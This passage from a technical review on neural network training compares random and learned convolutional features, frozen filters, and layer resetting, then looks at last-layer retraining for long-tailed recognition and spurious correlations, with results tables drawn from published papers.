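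Random features work well on easy data. On MNIST, *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports about 99.4% accuracy with random weights, close to the 99.6% of a fully trained ResNet-18. CIFAR-10 is harder, and *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compares the best random and trained networks of each depth on it:

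| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 89.3 | 14.5 |

The third layer adds 6 points when its filters are trained and almost nothing when they are random. The comparison favours the random networks, which had twice as many filters in their first layers and a trained scale and bias in every layer. In the 2018 paper, a random ResNet-18 and a random DenseNet with only the last layer trained both scored below 74.8% on CIFAR-10.

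In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), Amid, Anil and colleagues used the single output of a separate, untrained network as each random feature. For CIFAR they generated 3,072 features per image, matching the number of pixel values, so that any gain over raw pixels would come from better features rather than more of them. Every architecture beat the raw pixels, but neither size nor depth helped, and a shallow convolutional network gave the best features.

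On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 3.4% accuracy on raw pixels and 12.2% on 31,568 random features, while a fully trained ResNet-18 reaches about 70%. The classifier on random features has more than 31 million trainable weights, more than the whole of ResNet-50, so a lack of trainable weights can't explain its low accuracy.

Up to a million random features don't close the gap either. *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* (2017) approximated kernels (fixed measures of similarity between inputs) with random features that mimic particular network designs. On CIFAR-10, trained convolutional networks consistently beat the matching random features. The random features beat only a fully connected network, a design poorly suited to photographs.

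He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, cite a proof that imitating a single ReLU unit can take exponentially many fixed random features, or exponentially large output weights, as the number of inputs grows. A trained network needs only one unit, which helps explain why fixed features can do worse. They also studied networks in which some of the hidden units are trainable and the rest stay random. For one family of functions with five input dimensions and badly chosen random weights, training 4.1% of the units achieves 90% of the possible reduction in their upper limit on the error.

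That result is weaker than it sounds. The formula makes the limit proportional to (1 + 66.9 P)^(−1.75), so full training lowers it by a factor of about 1,600. Training 4.1% lowers it by a factor of 10, which leaves it about 160 times higher than with full training. The analysis also concerns how well a network can approximate smooth functions, not how accurately it classifies images.

### Random filters with trained combinations

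In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained every part of standard image networks except the spatial filters, which combine neighbouring pixels and stayed frozen at their random starting values. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and three similar networks lost only 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while networks such as ResNet-18 lost at least 16. On ImageNet, most networks lost 3 to 8 points and ResNet-18 lost 35.

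The networks that lost little accuracy have a pointwise convolution after each spatial one. A pointwise convolution computes weighted sums of the channels at each position separately. If nothing lies between the two layers, they are equivalent to one spatial convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the random filters. Training the pointwise weights therefore trains these combined filters indirectly. In ResNet-50 this holds only roughly, because normalization and a ReLU separate the layers.

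To test the explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced every spatial convolution in a ResNet-18 with one that has E times as many filters, followed directly by a pointwise convolution. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, each from a single run.

| Network | Random spatial filters | Trained spatial filters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| E = 1 | 61.28 | 71.82 |
| E = 8 | 71.30 | 71.88 |
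| E = 64 | 72.46 | 71.94 |

Counting dimensions explains where the gap closes. In a layer with c input and c output channels, each 3 × 3 filter has 9c weights. The layer has E · c random filters, and their weighted sums can produce every possible filter once E is at least 9. E = 8 is just short of that. At E = 64 the network can compute everything that the unmodified trained network can, and such a layer has about seven times as many trainable weights as an ordinary convolution.

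The filters in this design are random, but the features change throughout training, so it does not test fixed features. Similarly, a junction layer in front of a fixed simplex restores a learned classifier. The unmodified ResNet-18 comes closer to testing fixed features, and its accuracy drops by almost half even though its last layer and normalization remain trainable.

Features can adapt even with very few trainable parameters. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all the weights of convolutional networks at random values and trained only the scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each channel. They reported surprisingly high accuracy given these limits and found that training switched off about a third of the random features. Accuracy depends less on how many weights are frozen than on whether the remaining ones can change the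 last layer's input.

### Resetting layers after training

Another way to find out which layers need training is to undo the training one layer at a time. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image networks, replaced one layer's weights, and measured the error again without retraining. They tried both the layer's values from before training and new random values from the same distribution.

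In a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights did so only for the first hidden layer and did little harm in later layers. In a wider set of experiments, resetting the classifier also did little harm. Zhang and colleagues call layers that tolerate this reset ambient and the others critical. Layers were more often ambient when they were larger, and less often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

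Resetting the classifier matrix W to its initial values after training is close to using a fixed classifier. The features were trained alongside that particular random W, so they still worked after the reset, but they had no relation to a newly drawn W. The choice of matrix may be arbitrary, but it must be made before the features are trained. The initial values may still work partly because these networks were trained without weight decay, so the trained W is the initial W plus its updates.

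In VGG networks the critical layers were again the early ones. In residual networks they were spread through the network, usually at the first block of each stage, where the size of the feature maps changes. The other blocks could often be reset even to fresh random values with little loss of accuracy, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal past them, but the final linear layer could not.

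Layers that can safely be reset one at a time can't necessarily be reset together. Resetting all the ambient layers at once ruined deeper networks, but resetting about half of them in a well-chosen pattern did not. Zhang and colleagues therefore also froze these blocks from the start, or removed them, and trained the rest. The table gives test error in percent.

| Data | Network | Fully trained | Blocks frozen at random | Blocks removed |
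|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

In ResNet-152, 46 of the 50 blocks were frozen at random weights and four were trained. On CIFAR-10, the network did as well without the frozen blocks. On ImageNet, keeping them lowered the error by almost 6 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network needs these random layers there. But in ResNet-50, keeping the frozen blocks gave a higher error than removing them. The four trained blocks account for most of the accuracy in every case. The ImageNet errors are also high because the networks had no batch normalization. With batch normalization and weight decay, ResNet-50 had an error of 25.0%.

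### Retraining the classifier for rare classes

Random features fail because they give the classifier too little useful information. If the features are good, retraining the classifier alone can improve a network considerably. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network as usual on the long-tailed dataset ImageNet-LT, then froze the feature extractor and trained a new classifier for ten epochs, sampling every class equally often.

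They also retrained larger parts of the same ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent, with classes grouped by number of training images.

| Retrained part | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole network, a tenth of the learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
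| Last block and classifier | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Classifier only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining less of the network gave better results. The features had been learned from ordinary, unbalanced batches, and using balanced batches in the first stage made them worse, so the unequal class sizes had harmed mostly the classifier.

The damage was largely in the lengths of the class vectors. Common classes had longer vectors and so tended to get larger logits. Kang and colleagues kept the vectors' directions from ordinary training and learned only one scaling factor per class. This reached 49.9% accuracy, slightly more than retraining all two million classifier weights. Dividing each vector by a power of its length, with no further training, reached 49.4%.

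A fixed simplex classifier has class vectors of equal length from the start, but fixing alone didn't bring comparable gains on long-tailed data. The timing probably explains the difference. While the features are still training, favouring common classes lowers the loss, and the feature extractor can build that preference into the features. Kang and colleagues corrected the lengths after the features had stopped training.

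Retraining the classifier still improves accuracy on rare classes when the original training already corrected for class size. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, started from networks trained with Balanced Softmax, which adds the logarithm of each class's number of images to its logit during training only. Freezing the features and retraining the classifier on balanced batches raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 5.15 points on CIFAR-100 (imbalance 0.01), 6.92 on ImageNet-LT and 9.78 on Places-LT, but lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

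The method corrects for class size twice, because it keeps Balanced Softmax in the second stage, where the batches are already balanced. A classifier that fitted those batches perfectly would set each class's logit too low by the logarithm of its number of images. This favours rare classes, as the test-time correction of Gao and colleagues does. Some of the gain may therefore come from predicting rare classes more often, which would also explain the trade-off on ImageNet-LT.

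### Retraining the classifier against misleading cues

A network can also learn to rely on features that happen to be common in a class. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so a network can score well by using the background. Researchers measure this reliance with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

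In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first checked whether such a network learns anything about the birds. A ResNet-50 trained on this data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% on images with a plain grey background. When every training bird had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the original images and 94% on those with a grey background. The features described the birds well, but the classifier gave too much weight to the background.

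The proposed remedy is to discard the classifier and train a new one on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. The tasks in the other three datasets are to predict hair colour in photos of celebrities, the logical relation between two sentences, and whether a comment is toxic. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, retrained | Average, before | Average, retrained |
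|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue usually gives the right answer. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels, got worst-group accuracies between 1.5 points lower and 3.0 points higher than retraining only the last layer. All these networks had been pre-trained on large datasets, and ImageNet contains many bird species, so the networks may have learned some of the useful features before they saw the misleading data.

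Retraining the last layer fails when the network hasn't learned the needed features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new linear classifier could recover the vehicle from the features almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, but not when the match was perfect. Retraining the last layer also fell short in ImageNet networks, which tend to recognize objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

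Later work found gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining helps for some reason besides group balance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained the gains. Features that collapse on the training images might bias the classifier toward the majority groups, and retraining on held-out images would undo this. But the features didn't collapse, even in training runs three times the normal length.

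Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training set and in the held-out set used to retrain the last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a whole network trained at the held-out set's ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The methods behind the earlier gains balanced the held-out data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. On these benchmarks, group balance therefore mainly affects the last layer.

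A network with a fixed classifier can't learn that weighting in its last layer, so it has to combine the evidence from bird and background in earlier layers. Engineers could replace the fixed matrix with a retrained one after training, but the features might mix the two cues too thoroughly for a linear layer to separate them. None of these papers tested this.
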